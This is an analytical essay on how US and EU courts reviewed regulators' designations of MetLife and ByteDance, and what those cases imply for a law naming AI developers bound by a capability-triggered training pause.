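# What Court Challenges to Regulatory Designation in Finance and Digital Markets Imply for Naming AI Developers Bound by a Pause

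## How regulators name firms and how courts review the choice

Suppose an AI developer tells its regulator that a new model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance by law that triggers a pause. The developer must then stop certain training runs or hold back a release. Pausing one developer achieves little if rivals a few months behind can carry on, so the pause is meant to bind them too, and the regulator has to decide which rivals to name. It knows a fair amount about the developer that came forward but much less about the others, and any firm it names may sue.

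A pause designation, a decision that names an AI developer as bound by a pause, is still hypothetical. But regulators in finance and digital markets can already designate individual firms, which then have duties that their competitors do not. Some of these firms have challenged their designations in court. In 2016 a US judge rescinded the designation of the insurer MetLife as a threat to financial stability, while in 2024 the EU's General Court upheld the designation of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a digital gatekeeper.

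### Defining the firms in the law or naming them one by one

A legislature that wants to impose obligations on only some firms can define those firms in the law by a feature that anyone can measure. A firm is then covered as soon as it fits the definition, without anyone having to make a decision about it. Alternatively, the legislature can describe the kind of firm it wants to cover and let a regulator decide which firms qualify. The regulator's decision about a named firm or service is called a designation.

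US financial law uses both methods. Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act (12 U.S.C. § 5365), which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, requires the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve must also set stricter standards for nonbank financial companies that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has designated. A large bank group can therefore tell from its balance sheet whether the standards apply to it, but an insurer of the same size is not subject to them until FSOC votes to designate it.

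Another provision, § 5327 of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, covers bank groups that had at least $50 billion in assets at the start of 2010 and had taken part in a government rescue programme. If one of them later stops being a bank holding company, the law treats it as though FSOC had designated it, so it can't avoid oversight just by giving up that status. Congress in effect defined a closed group of firms without naming any of them.

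Defining covered firms by statute is fast and treats rivals alike. A covered firm can dispute the arithmetic or challenge the law itself, but there is no official's judgment about that firm for a court to review. However, a statutory threshold becomes outdated. The $250 billion threshold for banks was $50 billion until 2018, and changing it required another Act of Congress. A threshold for AI developers, based on spending or the computing power used in training, would probably need changing much sooner. A regulator with the power to designate firms can respond as the facts change, but each decision names a firm and gives reasons that the firm can challenge.

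### Section 113: a judgment with no numbers in it

FSOC, a council of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, designates nonbank companies under section 113 of Dodd-Frank. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, requires a vote of at least two thirds of the serving voting members, including the chair, and FSOC cannot delegate the vote to staff. Collyer (2016) explains in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that a company is eligible only if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenues or assets.

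FSOC may then designate the company on either of two grounds, which Collyer calls determination standards. Under the first, FSOC concludes that the company's "material financial distress" might endanger the US financial system. Under the second, FSOC concludes that the company's activities might themselves endanger it, whether or not the company is in distress, because of their nature, size or concentration, or because of how closely they tie the company to others. FSOC relied only on the first when it designated MetLife.

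Congress also listed ten factors that FSOC must consider:

- the company's leverage
- its off-balance-sheet exposures
- its dealings with other significant financial companies
- its importance as a source of credit and of liquidity
- its importance as a source of credit for low-income, minority or underserved communities
- how far it manages assets for others instead of owning them
- the nature, size and mix of its activities
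- how far other regulators already supervise it
- its financial assets
- its liabilities, including its reliance on short-term funding

An eleventh entry lets FSOC add any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. None of the factors has a weight or a cut-off, so FSOC could in principle designate one of two companies with similar accounts and not the other, and it would have to explain why. To make its approach more predictable, FSOC publishes guidance on how it will decide.

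The Federal Reserve supervises a designated company. It must set standards for the company's capital, liquidity and risk management, limit its concentration of exposures, and require a plan for winding it up in an orderly way if it fails. FSOC can vote to designate a company before the detailed standards exist. Both sides in the MetLife case agreed that the Federal Reserve had not yet written any specific standards for MetLife when FSOC designated it.

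FSOC last designated a nonbank firm more than a decade ago, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, and the last firms still designated lost that status early in the first Trump administration. FSOC's March 2026 proposal, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, would replace its guidance. FSOC was still working on the final version in July, according to a meeting summary from the U.S. Treasury (2026).

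### Article 3: numbers first, then argument

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, lets the European Commission designate gatekeepers, firms that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The route must be a core platform service, one of ten types of digital service listed in the Act, including search engines, social networks, operating systems and virtual assistants. Under Article 3, a gatekeeper must meet three requirements. Each is worded broadly but has a numerical test, and if a firm passes the test, the Commission presumes that it meets the requirement.

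| Requirement | Facts that raise the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
| A core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year |
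| An entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

A firm that meets every threshold must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it. The Commission "shall designate" such a firm, whereas FSOC "may" designate one. The firm can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, it does not meet the requirements even though it meets the thresholds. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission may reject them within the same 45 working days. If they do, it may open a market investigation, a longer inquiry into whether the firm is a gatekeeper.

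The Commission can also designate a firm that misses one or more of the thresholds. No presumption applies in that case, so the Commission must find, after a market investigation, that the firm meets each of the three requirements. It considers factors such as network effects, access to data, and how hard users find it to switch. This is much closer to what FSOC does under section 113. Unlike FSOC, though, the Commission may designate a firm below the thresholds on the facts available if the firm persistently and significantly obstructs the investigation, which matters for any regulator that depends on firms for its information.

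A designated gatekeeper must follow a list of conduct rules. For instance, it may not combine personal data from its different services without the user's consent, rank its own products above similar ones from other firms, or stop businesses from offering better prices elsewhere. It must also let users take their data with them. The firm has six months to comply after the Commission lists the service, and the Commission must review at least every three years whether the firm still qualifies as a gatekeeper.

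### What each court may do

A company that FSOC has designated has 30 days to sue, either in its home district or in Washington. The judicial review clause of section 113, in the U.S. Code (2011), limits the court to deciding whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious". Courts apply this test to US agencies of all kinds. The judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors, explained its decision rationally, and avoided any clear error of judgment. A judge who would have decided differently must still uphold a decision that has a rational basis. Collyer describes the test as highly deferential but "not toothless", since an agency may not, for example, abandon its own earlier policy without saying so.

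The court must either dismiss the company's action or order FSOC to rescind the designation; it cannot narrow the designation or attach conditions to it. Section 113 does not bar FSOC from voting to designate the company again, with better reasons.

In the EU the firm brings an action for annulment. Article 263 of the EU's main operating treaty, in the version that the European Union (2012) published, allows a firm two months to challenge a decision addressed to it and sets out four grounds:

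- the institution lacked the power to act
- it broke an essential procedural requirement
- it infringed the treaties or any rule of law relating to their application
- it misused its powers

EU judges ask whether a designation was lawful, which on paper is a broader question than whether it was rational. In the General Court case *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), for example, the company argued that the Commission had misapplied Article 3 of the Digital Markets Act, infringed its rights of defence and breached equal treatment. How much broader the review is in practice depends on how closely the judges examine the Commission's assessment of the facts.

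If the firm wins, the court declares the decision void. The court has slightly more discretion than its American counterpart, because *Article 264* of the same treaty lets it keep some effects of a void act in place if it considers this necessary. The Commission must then take whatever steps the judgment requires. The losing side can appeal from the General Court to the Court of Justice on points of law only, and an appeal does not suspend the judgment (European Parliament, *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union*). ByteDance has appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) set the hearing for May 2026, and one of its Advocates General, whose opinions do not bind it, delivered an opinion in October. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) describes this as the first opinion in a DMA case to reach that court.

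### How a pause differs from these duties

Designation by FSOC or the Commission does not stop a firm's business. TikTok can still show videos and an insurer can still sell policies, but the duties govern how they do it. Some of the DMA's duties ban particular practices outright, but the service itself continues. Article 9 even allows the Commission to suspend a duty if, because of exceptional circumstances beyond the gatekeeper's control, compliance would endanger the viability of its operation in the EU. A developer whose only business is building new models might argue on the first day of a pause that compliance similarly threatens its viability.

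Dodd-Frank does contain powers that resemble a pause, but designation alone does not trigger them. If a company's wind-up plan is not credible and the company fails to submit a better one in time, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation may jointly restrict its growth, activities or operations. After two more years without an adequate plan, they may order it to sell assets. Under section 120, FSOC may also recommend that other regulators prohibit a financial activity. It must first invite public comment and consider the cost to long-term economic growth, and those regulators decide whether to impose the ban. A pause designation would impose at the start the kind of restriction that Congress left to the end of a long process or to a different agency. That is a reason for caution in applying either case to a pause, since the judges were considering milder burdens.

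Regulators enforcing a pause would also have less time to name firms. FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation and voted to designate it in December 2014, seventeen months later. The DMA is faster, but its two months for notification, 45 working days for designation and six months for compliance still add up to about ten months. Both processes would be too slow if the worry is that a rival will finish training a dangerous model within a few months.

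In an emergency, Section 113 lets FSOC waive the usual notice and hearing by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, provided that it tells the company within 24 hours. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, which FSOC must schedule within another fifteen. This is the nearest existing model for an urgent pause, though it only speeds up the start of supervision. Article 3 of the DMA has no equivalent. Litigation is also slow. The General Court took eight months to decide ByteDance's case under its expedited procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024), in its press release *Digital Markets Act*. A six-month pause would have ended before the judgment.

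The effect of a pause on one AI developer also depends on whether its rivals are bound. Extra capital makes an insurer safer whether or not FSOC designates other firms, and TikTok's users can take their data elsewhere whatever the Commission decides about other platforms. ByteDance did compare itself with competitors in its equal treatment argument, but that was a complaint about fairness. With a pause, the treatment of rivals affects whether the measure works at all. If the regulator binds three developers out of four, the fourth may reach the same capability anyway, and the other three will have given up their lead for a fairly small gain in safety.

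This makes a successful lawsuit by a single developer more serious than it would be in finance. In either kind of action, the court cannot add a firm that the regulator left out. Under a clause like section 113's, a US court that found fault with one designation would have to order it rescinded. The other developers would still be bound, though there would be less reason to bind them. An EU court could in theory use its power to preserve some effects of the void decision, but it is hard to say whether it would do so against the firm that had just won. A legislature drafting a pause law might prefer to settle the point in the text.

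## The case for proof firm by firm: MetLife's 2016 win

A firm that a regulator designates takes on costs that its competitors avoid. On one view, the regulator should therefore show how that particular firm would cause harm and what designating it would cost. MetLife argued for something close to this in its lawsuit against FSOC and won in March 2016.

Part of the case for this view is about how to think about risk. Any disaster looks grave once you assume that it has happened. A regulator that studies only the consequences of a firm's failure can't tell a firm that is likely to fail from one that almost certainly won't, and it may end up designating whichever is biggest. Academic Experts in Financial Regulation (2016), a group of professors who supported MetLife on appeal, argued that risk regulation always has to ask how likely an event is as well as how much damage it would do. Flooding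 is a real danger in some places, they wrote, but close to impossible on top of a mountain in the desert. One of their examples was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which estimates the probability of an accident at a power plant along with the damage, and does not prepare every plant for the worst possible scenario. (The professors disclosed that the Judicial Education Project had helped to pay for their brief.)

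They thought the likelihood of failure mattered a great deal for an insurer. A bank lends for years at a time with money its depositors can withdraw tomorrow, so a panic can force it to sell assets quickly and at a loss. A life insurer mostly owes money far in the future, on dates it can predict fairly well, and it buys long-term assets to match. Policyholders who cash in early often face penalties and tax. MetLife's short-term debt was only 0.27 percent of its assets. These facts don't prove that a large life insurer can't fail, but a regulator that starts by assuming failure has no reason to consider them.

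Specific claims are also easier for a firm to answer. If a regulator says only that a company's lenders could lose money, the company has nothing to rebut, since this is true of anyone who borrows. If the regulator says that a certain group of banks would lose a tenth of their capital, the company can check the figures and dispute them. In its *Brief for Appellee* (2016), MetLife complained that FSOC kept changing its case. FSOC had defined material financial distress as imminent danger of insolvency or default. According to MetLife, FSOC then assumed much worse, including the failure of all of MetLife's insurance subsidiaries at once.

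Finally, if a regulator ignores the cost of the new duties, designation could weaken a company and increase the risk of the failure it was meant to prevent.

### From the guidance to the ruling

FSOC published its guidance in April 2012, after three rounds of public consultation. Under its three-stage process, FSOC would first apply numerical thresholds to a large group of companies, then study those that crossed them, using mostly public and regulatory information, and finally collect information directly from the companies that still worried it. FSOC declined to reduce the final decision to a formula because it thought each company might threaten the financial system in its own way. FSOC and MetLife both thought the decision had to be about the individual company.

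The first two stages took place inside FSOC, and MetLife did not learn that it was under consideration until it reached the third, on 16 July 2013. Between September 2013 and September 2014, MetLife's representatives met FSOC staff 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. FSOC voted to propose designation on 4 September 2014, held a hearing on 3 November, and designated MetLife on 18 December by nine votes to one. These figures come from Collyer, the federal district judge who decided the case.

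FSOC gave four main reasons for designating MetLife. MetLife's counterparties (the firms and funds with financial claims on it) could suffer significant losses if it got into financial trouble. MetLife might have to sell assets quickly, disrupting the markets for them. Existing regulation would not prevent either. And MetLife was so complex that winding it up would take a long time, which would prolong the uncertainty.

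S. Roy Woodall, who held the seat that Dodd-Frank reserves for an independent member with insurance expertise, cast the vote against designation. He objected that FSOC had relied on "implausible, contrived scenarios" in place of substantial evidence. Adam Hamm, the state insurance commissioners' nonvoting representative, also dissented, because he thought FSOC had given too little weight to state regulators' ability to stop a panic. The two members who knew the insurance industry best therefore both opposed designation, though they could still have been wrong about the wider financial system.

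MetLife sued on 13 January 2015, according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016). Collyer ruled on 30 March 2016, at first under seal. In a two-page order, she gave MetLife judgment on two of its claims and part of a third, rejected the rest of its motion, and rescinded the designation. She found three faults in FSOC's decision, and her opinion suggests that any one of them would have been enough to overturn it.

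### The promise to assess vulnerability

Section 113 lists the factors FSOC must consider but does not explain how they fit together. In its guidance, FSOC sorted them into six categories, in two groups. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over the company's services) would show how much the company's distress might hurt the wider economy. Leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation would show how vulnerable the company was to distress. FSOC added that companies with a lot of debt, little ready cash and little supervision were "more likely to be more vulnerable".

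When FSOC designated MetLife, it assumed the company was in distress and used all six categories to assess the effects. MetLife had objected to this approach during the process, and FSOC replied in its final decision that neither the Dodd-Frank Act nor the guidance required it to evaluate how likely distress was. FSOC's lawyers made the same argument in court. They said FSOC examined a company's vulnerabilities to see how these might affect other firms in a crisis, not to estimate the probability of the crisis. Collyer thought the wording of the guidance ruled this out, because FSOC had given the two groups of categories different purposes and, by writing "more likely", had committed itself to considering likelihood.

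The main precedent was *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. The Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, had begun to treat isolated swear words as violations after years of letting them pass, and the Court upheld the change. Under *Fox*, an agency doesn't have to convince a judge that a new policy is better than the old one. The statute has to permit the new policy, and the agency has to prefer it and have good reasons for it. The agency must also ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, and if people have seriously relied on the old policy, it must explain the change in more detail.

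FSOC could perhaps have met this test easily. Its final decision said that MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise threshold", which sounds like a reason for dropping the promise. At oral argument, its lawyer said that even if FSOC had changed its position, this remark explained why. Collyer held that the argument came too late, and that it failed anyway because FSOC had made the remark while discussing what the statute required, before turning to the guidance. The lawyer also told her that FSOC's position had been consistent all along, so she could hardly assess its reasons for changing it.

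On appeal, FSOC pointed to its three earlier designations, of AIG, General Electric's finance arm and Prudential. MetLife answered that FSOC had not acknowledged any policy change in those decisions either, and had refused to let MetLife see the full versions. The first point seems right as a reading of *Fox*, because the requirement to be open about changes would not mean much if an agency could change its policy just by ignoring it several times.

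The case turned largely on procedure, as Simpson Thacher said, but the procedure affected the substance. MetLife had focused much of its effort on showing that it was unlikely to get into distress, because FSOC had said this would count. FSOC had even told state insurance regulators that it would assess vulnerability when it asked them for information about MetLife. It then treated the likelihood of distress as irrelevant, so much of MetLife's evidence could not affect the outcome, however strong it was.

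### Exposures without losses

In its guidance, FSOC had also defined a threat to financial stability as harm to financial markets severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". The harm could spread through exposure, where other firms have such large claims on the company that its distress would "materially impair" them, or through asset liquidation, where the company sells so much so quickly that prices fall and other holders of similar assets lose money. FSOC relied on both channels in MetLife's case.

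A bank's gross exposure to a company is the most it can lose directly if the company fails, but the actual loss could be a small fraction of that. Suppose a bank has lent a company $100 million and holds $80 million of government bonds as collateral. If the company fails, the bank can sell the bonds, which leaves $20 million at risk. If it recovers half of that in the bankruptcy, it loses $10 million. Whether that loss matters depends on how much capital the bank has.

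FSOC added up gross exposures. Investment funds and large banks held $30.6 billion of MetLife's funding-agreement-backed securities, which are bonds whose repayment depends on contracts with the insurer. FSOC wrote that the holders "could sustain losses" if MetLife became distressed. Collyer found this phrase or a near equivalent in more than a dozen places in the analysis, with no figure attached. FSOC did not estimate the losses but assumed they would be large enough to damage the economy.

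MetLife also argued that FSOC should have subtracted $48.7 billion from its total for exposures, because counterparties held collateral against them. FSOC replied that collateral moves the danger elsewhere. If MetLife failed, its counterparties would sell their collateral, which could push down prices and hurt other investors with similar assets. This worry is reasonable, but it implies that losses through exposure would be smaller, even if the effects of asset sales were larger, and FSOC put no number on either change. FSOC had kept both exposures and asset sales as ways MetLife could threaten the economy. Collyer pointed out that if collateral really did shift the danger, the logical conclusion was that the threat came through asset sales and not through exposures.

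FSOC had also stated that its exposure figures were not estimates of expected losses, but were meant to show how interconnected MetLife was and to allow comparison with other institutions. Collyer thought this would have suited the other ground for designation in section 113, under which a company's size or interconnectedness can be a threat by itself. FSOC had relied only on material financial distress, which requires a causal link between the company's distress and the damage. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," and FSOC had not projected the losses, which institutions would have to react to them, or how markets would become unstable as a result.

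MetLife had supplied some of the missing figures. The world's regulators keep a list of banks whose failure could endanger the global system. By MetLife's account, the largest exposure to it of any bank on that list was $3.2 billion, after allowing for collateral and expected recoveries, and no listed bank, or insurer on a similar list, would lose more than 2 percent of its equity if MetLife became insolvent. For comparison, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had recently agreed to mortgage settlements of $13 billion and $16.65 billion without getting into distress.

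MetLife also used the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe downturn. The Federal Reserve defines "severe" by setting values for 28 variables, such as unemployment and interest rates. All eight US banks on the global list had passed the quantitative part of the 2014 tests. MetLife calculated that if these banks lost their entire exposure to MetLife, adjusted for what policyholders' claims would recover, their capital would fall by only a tiny fraction of the fall in the harshest test.

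These are a litigant's numbers, and Collyer did not rule on whether they were correct. They also leave out the kind of panic FSOC worried about, in which investors with no connection to MetLife pull back from many firms at once because they don't know who has lost money. It is hard to capture that by listing losses bank by bank. Still, the figures suggest that FSOC could have estimated direct losses with tools its own members already used. It could then have explained why it expected the indirect effects to be so much larger.

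The argument about asset sales depended on a longer chain of events. Large numbers of policyholders would have to cash in their policies at once, despite the penalties. MetLife would have to forgo its contractual right to delay payments. State regulators would have to do nothing, or freeze withdrawals in a way that frightened other insurers' customers. MetLife said FSOC had assumed each of these steps contrary to all historical experience, and that state regulators had often frozen withdrawals from failing insurers without starting a wider run. A defender of FSOC could answer that no insurer of MetLife's size had ever failed, so past failures may be a poor guide. In that case, FSOC needed to explain why size would change what policyholders and regulators do.

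The two sides did argue in detail about one step, the sale of MetLife's assets. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman modelled the sales under very severe assumptions and concluded that the company could raise enough cash without seriously disrupting markets. FSOC objected that the model had MetLife selling its most liquid assets first, and preferred a simulation in which the company sold assets in random order. MetLife replied that its directors would not sell at random, because they have a duty to limit the company's losses. So FSOC had done some modelling, which Collyer did not discuss, and her remark that its assessment "hardly adhered to any standard" may be a little harsh. But the exchange also shows why firm-specific claims are useful, since each side had described how it expected the sales to go and the other could say what was wrong with the description.

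### The cost of designation to MetLife

When FSOC issued the guidance in 2012, it stated that it did not intend to analyze costs and benefits for individual companies, because cost was not one of the factors listed in section 113. Collyer therefore needed a reason other than an unannounced change of policy to fault FSOC on cost.

She found it in *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015, while MetLife's case was under way. One provision of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate power plants only if it finds that doing so is "appropriate and necessary". The EPA had made this finding while treating cost as irrelevant, although it estimated the cost at about $9.6 billion a year. The Court held that this was unreasonable, because "appropriate" is a broad word that naturally covers all the relevant factors, and because it would not be rational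 to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of benefit.

Section 113 also uses the word "appropriate", but it tells FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate". For the same reasoning to apply to FSOC, cost therefore had to be related to risk. FSOC argued that it wasn't, because the only question was whether MetLife's distress could threaten the financial system, and compliance costs had no bearing on that. Collyer answered that the risks in section 113 include the risk that a company gets into distress in the first place, as FSOC itself had recognised in the guidance. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more vulnerable, and FSOC never responded. Without considering cost, FSOC could not know whether designation would do more harm than good.

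FSOC also noted that other parts of Dodd-Frank mention cost expressly, which suggested that Congress had left it out of section 113 on purpose. Collyer replied that the Supreme Court had rejected the same argument about the Clean Air Act. Finally, FSOC argued that it made more sense to consider cost later, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for insurers and the cost of complying with them was unknown. But courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time. FSOC had said in 2014 that it had no duty to weigh cost, and had not said that it would do so once the standards were ready.

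This part of the ruling has the weakest support of the three in the text of the statute. The EPA had to find that regulation was appropriate, whereas FSOC considers the extra factors that it "deems appropriate", which seems to give FSOC more discretion. The link between cost and risk also depends on reading section 113 as partly about a company's vulnerability, and Collyer took that reading from the guidance. If FSOC openly removed vulnerability from its guidance, the argument about cost would weaken too. MetLife also argued more broadly that an agency must always consider whether its action would help or hurt its own aims, whatever the exact words of the statute, and that argument would survive such a change.

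MetLife also told the appeals court that it was not asking for a formal cost-benefit analysis, in which an agency tries to express everything in dollars, and that Collyer had not required one. It wanted FSOC to meet a lighter duty, which was to consider whether designation would weaken the company. At the hearing in November 2014, MetLife's chief executive had given FSOC a specific possibility to consider, saying in confidence that the company had hired a firm to study breaking up MetLife if FSOC designated it. In January 2016 MetLife announced that it would part with most of its US retail business and gave the designation as one reason.

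This isn't obviously a cost to the public. If the danger lay in MetLife's size, FSOC might have welcomed a smaller MetLife. But the break-up might also have created companies that were less diversified and more likely to fail. FSOC could have argued for either view, but it had decided that the law did not require it to consider the question.

### What Collyer did not decide

MetLife lost its first argument, that FSOC had no power to designate it because it fell short of the 85 percent test for financial activities. More than 30 percent of MetLife's assets and 25 percent of its revenues were outside the US. MetLife claimed that this foreign business did not count toward the 85 percent, because the relevant law refers to insurance "in any State" and to investments made under state law. Collyer rejected this because the assets only had to be "related to" financial activities, and she thought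 that MetLife's foreign insurers clearly were. FSOC had also found a memorandum from 2000, when MetLife wanted the Federal Reserve to register it as a financial holding company. In it, MetLife's lawyers assured the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of the company's subsidiaries were financial.

Collyer accepted that FSOC has the authority to interpret the Dodd-Frank Act, but found that it erred by formally adopting one interpretation and then abandoning it without explanation. She did not decide whether the Act itself requires FSOC to assess how vulnerable a company is. MetLife argued on appeal that it does, regardless of the guidance, since leverage, existing regulation and reliance on short-term funding are all on the statutory list. That may be a good argument, but the ruling did not rest on it. Citing the case for a general rule that regulators must estimate the likelihood of harm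 therefore overstates what Collyer held.

Collyer had found enough to rescind the designation, so she did not decide MetLife's remaining arguments. Some concerned the evidence, including a complaint that FSOC had dismissed the work of state regulators. Others were constitutional objections to FSOC's procedures. MetLife also argued that FSOC should have considered regulating risky activities across the whole insurance industry instead of designating one company. By 2016 FSOC was considering that approach for asset managers, some of which handled far more money than MetLife owned. The ruling does not settle whether a regulator must consider regulating an activity before it designates a company. That question matters for anyone designing a pause, because a rule that applied to a type of training run would not need to name developers.

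Collyer also did not find that MetLife was safe. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported Treasury Secretary Jack Lew's complaint that her decision left one of the largest and most interconnected financial companies in the world with less oversight than before the financial crisis. Simpson Thacher thought that FSOC might be able to designate MetLife again if it first assessed the company's vulnerability, estimated the damage and weighed the cost. The government appealed, but the appeals court never ruled on the merits. Collyer's opinion is therefore a single trial judge's decision, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

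### Published criteria and predictions of harm in a pause

The most direct inference for a pause designation is that a regulator would have to follow its own published criteria, at least if the law provides for the same arbitrary-and-capricious review. If its guidance said it would name a developer only after assessing how likely that developer was to reach the capability threshold during the pause, it would have to make that assessment for every developer it named. If it came to believe the assessment was impossible or too slow, under *Fox* it could drop the criterion, provided it said so and gave its reasons. This might happen often, because AI changes quickly. A regulator that had adopted its criteria as binding rules might also need a new public consultation to change them, so it would have some reason to be careful about what it promised at the start.

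The regulator would also have to explain why it expected a developer's chips, staff and money to produce a particular dangerous ability, and how that ability would lead to damage. These resources are much like the exposures that FSOC added up for MetLife. Listing them may show that the developer could train a powerful model, but it does not amount to a prediction of harm. It is hard to say how much detail a court would want, because in Collyer's view FSOC had skipped this step altogether. A legislature could make the regulator's task easier by borrowing the ground in section 113 that FSOC did not use, so that the scale of a developer's activities could justify designation by itself and a list of its resources would at least be relevant evidence.

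## The case for designating without estimating likelihood or cost

FSOC's supporters thought Collyer had asked for something no regulator could supply. After the government appealed in April 2016, two former chairs of the Federal Reserve, two groups of law professors and several of the politicians behind Dodd-Frank sided with FSOC. Large firms had collapsed in 2008 with little warning, and these supporters believed Congress had created FSOC to find companies whose failure would do great damage, however unlikely that failure looked. They thought FSOC should therefore consider what would happen if a company got into distress, without having to estimate how likely that was, put a precise figure on the damage, or weigh the cost of supervision.

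### Failures that nobody predicted

FSOC's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) relied heavily on the example of AIG, the insurer the government had rescued in 2008. It quoted Donald Kohn, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, who told Congress that AIG had failed to protect itself against "a very unlikely event", a massive weakening of the housing market and the economy. Anyone estimating AIG's chance of failure a few years earlier would presumably have put it very low, and a regulator that trusted the estimate would have left AIG alone.

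*Scholars of Insurance and Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (Abramovsky, Beh and colleagues, 2016) uses the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008, to show how hard it is to foresee the consequences of a financial firm's failure. Regulators knew what was on Lehman's balance sheet and what state the markets were in, yet hardly anyone expected its bankruptcy to freeze the market for companies' short-term debt and start runs on money market funds. If regulators could not predict this just before it happened, FSOC had little hope of predicting the losses from an insurer's failure at some unknown date.

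*Brief Amicus Curiae of Ben S. Bernanke and Paul A. Volcker* (2016) noted that MetLife had also used emergency programmes run by the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the crisis. Abramovsky and colleagues put the support at around $20 billion, and added that MetLife was one of four companies to fail the Federal Reserve's stress test in 2012. This doesn't prove that MetLife would have failed without help, but it suggests that the company was more vulnerable than the professors on its side implied with their comparison to a desert mountaintop.

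FSOC's supporters also worried about timing. FSOC took seventeen months to designate MetLife, and the Federal Reserve can start supervising a company only after designation. If FSOC had to wait until a company was in danger, the company might fail before the new rules applied. Its managers may also take large risks in the hope of recovering, because a firm close to insolvency has little left to lose. Abramovsky and colleagues thought that a firm would hurry to take those risks if it knew that designation was coming. On this view, FSOC should designate a company while it is healthy. Bernanke and Volcker stressed that designation does not mean a company is in trouble.

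Some of this criticism overstates what the ruling required. Collyer faulted FSOC for not assessing how likely distress was, but she did not say the likelihood had to be high. FSOC could perhaps have found that distress at MetLife was improbable, explained that the damage would be enormous, and still designated the company.

MetLife had a more direct answer to the claim that nobody can assess vulnerability. It pointed out that the Federal Reserve runs stress tests to find weak firms, and that the Fed said in June 2016 that its proposed standards for designated insurers would make distress less likely. A regulator that claims to reduce a risk must have some idea of what increases it. This seems right, but it shows only that regulators can say which features make a firm more fragile. They may still be unable to say whether a firm's chance of failing within ten years is one in fifty or one in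 five thousand.

### What FSOC studied in place of probabilities

FSOC instead looked for features of MetLife's business that would spread trouble once it started. One was its securities lending programme, which had about $30 billion outstanding. MetLife lent bonds to other firms, took cash from them as security, and invested the cash in assets that were riskier and took longer to mature. If many borrowers returned the bonds and asked for their cash back at once, MetLife would have to sell those assets quickly, probably at a discount. AIG had suffered a run of this kind.

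Policyholders could cause a run too. They could cash in more than half of the $275 billion that MetLife owed in its traditional insurance business, including $50 billion with little or no penalty. MetLife's supporters had stressed that it carried little short-term debt, but FSOC also counted what it called operating debt, such as securities lending and the funding agreements that MetLife sold to investors. On that measure, MetLife owed $85 billion and had the second-highest leverage among its peers.

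These figures help to compare companies, even though none of them is a probability. An insurer that lends no securities and sells only policies with heavy surrender penalties would rank as less dangerous than MetLife, even if it were equally likely to fail.

Turning the same facts into a forecast of losses is much harder. *Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (2016), by 23 professors, explains why. The regulator would have to forecast how millions of investors would react to the news about MetLife, and then to each other's reactions, in a huge number of possible states of the economy. After Lehman failed, the distress of one money market fund led to a run on the whole $3 trillion sector. FSOC had found 65 such funds that a MetLife default could push into losses, but nobody could say how many it would take to start another run.

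Courts have often accepted that an agency need not quantify effects that can't be measured, and both groups of professors cited such cases. But Collyer objected that FSOC had projected no losses at all, not that its figures were imprecise. The government had a starting point for a rough range, since it told the appeals court that MetLife had acknowledged possible direct losses of $90 billion from its capital markets activities.

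### The text of section 113

The first ground for designation in section 113 is that a company's distress "could pose a threat" to US financial stability. Because the threat in this wording comes from the distress, FSOC read it as an instruction to assume the distress and ask what might follow. Another part of Dodd-Frank supports this reading, because under it FSOC must require supervision of companies that may pose risks "in the event of their material financial distress or failure". The law professors added that Congress wrote "could" here but "would" elsewhere in the Act, for example in a provision on foreign exchange contracts, so it presumably understood the difference between the two words.

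MetLife replied that FSOC had created an "irrebuttable presumption" of distress. It also argued that imposing heavy duties on a company with no plausible prospect of distress would be unreasonable, so FSOC had to treat vulnerability as an appropriate "risk-related factor" even if Congress had not listed it.

The two sides also disagreed about leverage, which Congress did list. MetLife said that FSOC had to consider leverage because indebted firms are more likely to fail. But a firm with a lot of debt also has to sell more assets once it is in trouble, which increases the damage. FSOC could consider leverage only for its effect on the damage and still comply with the statute. The wording therefore seems to favour FSOC, which may assess likelihood but does not have to.

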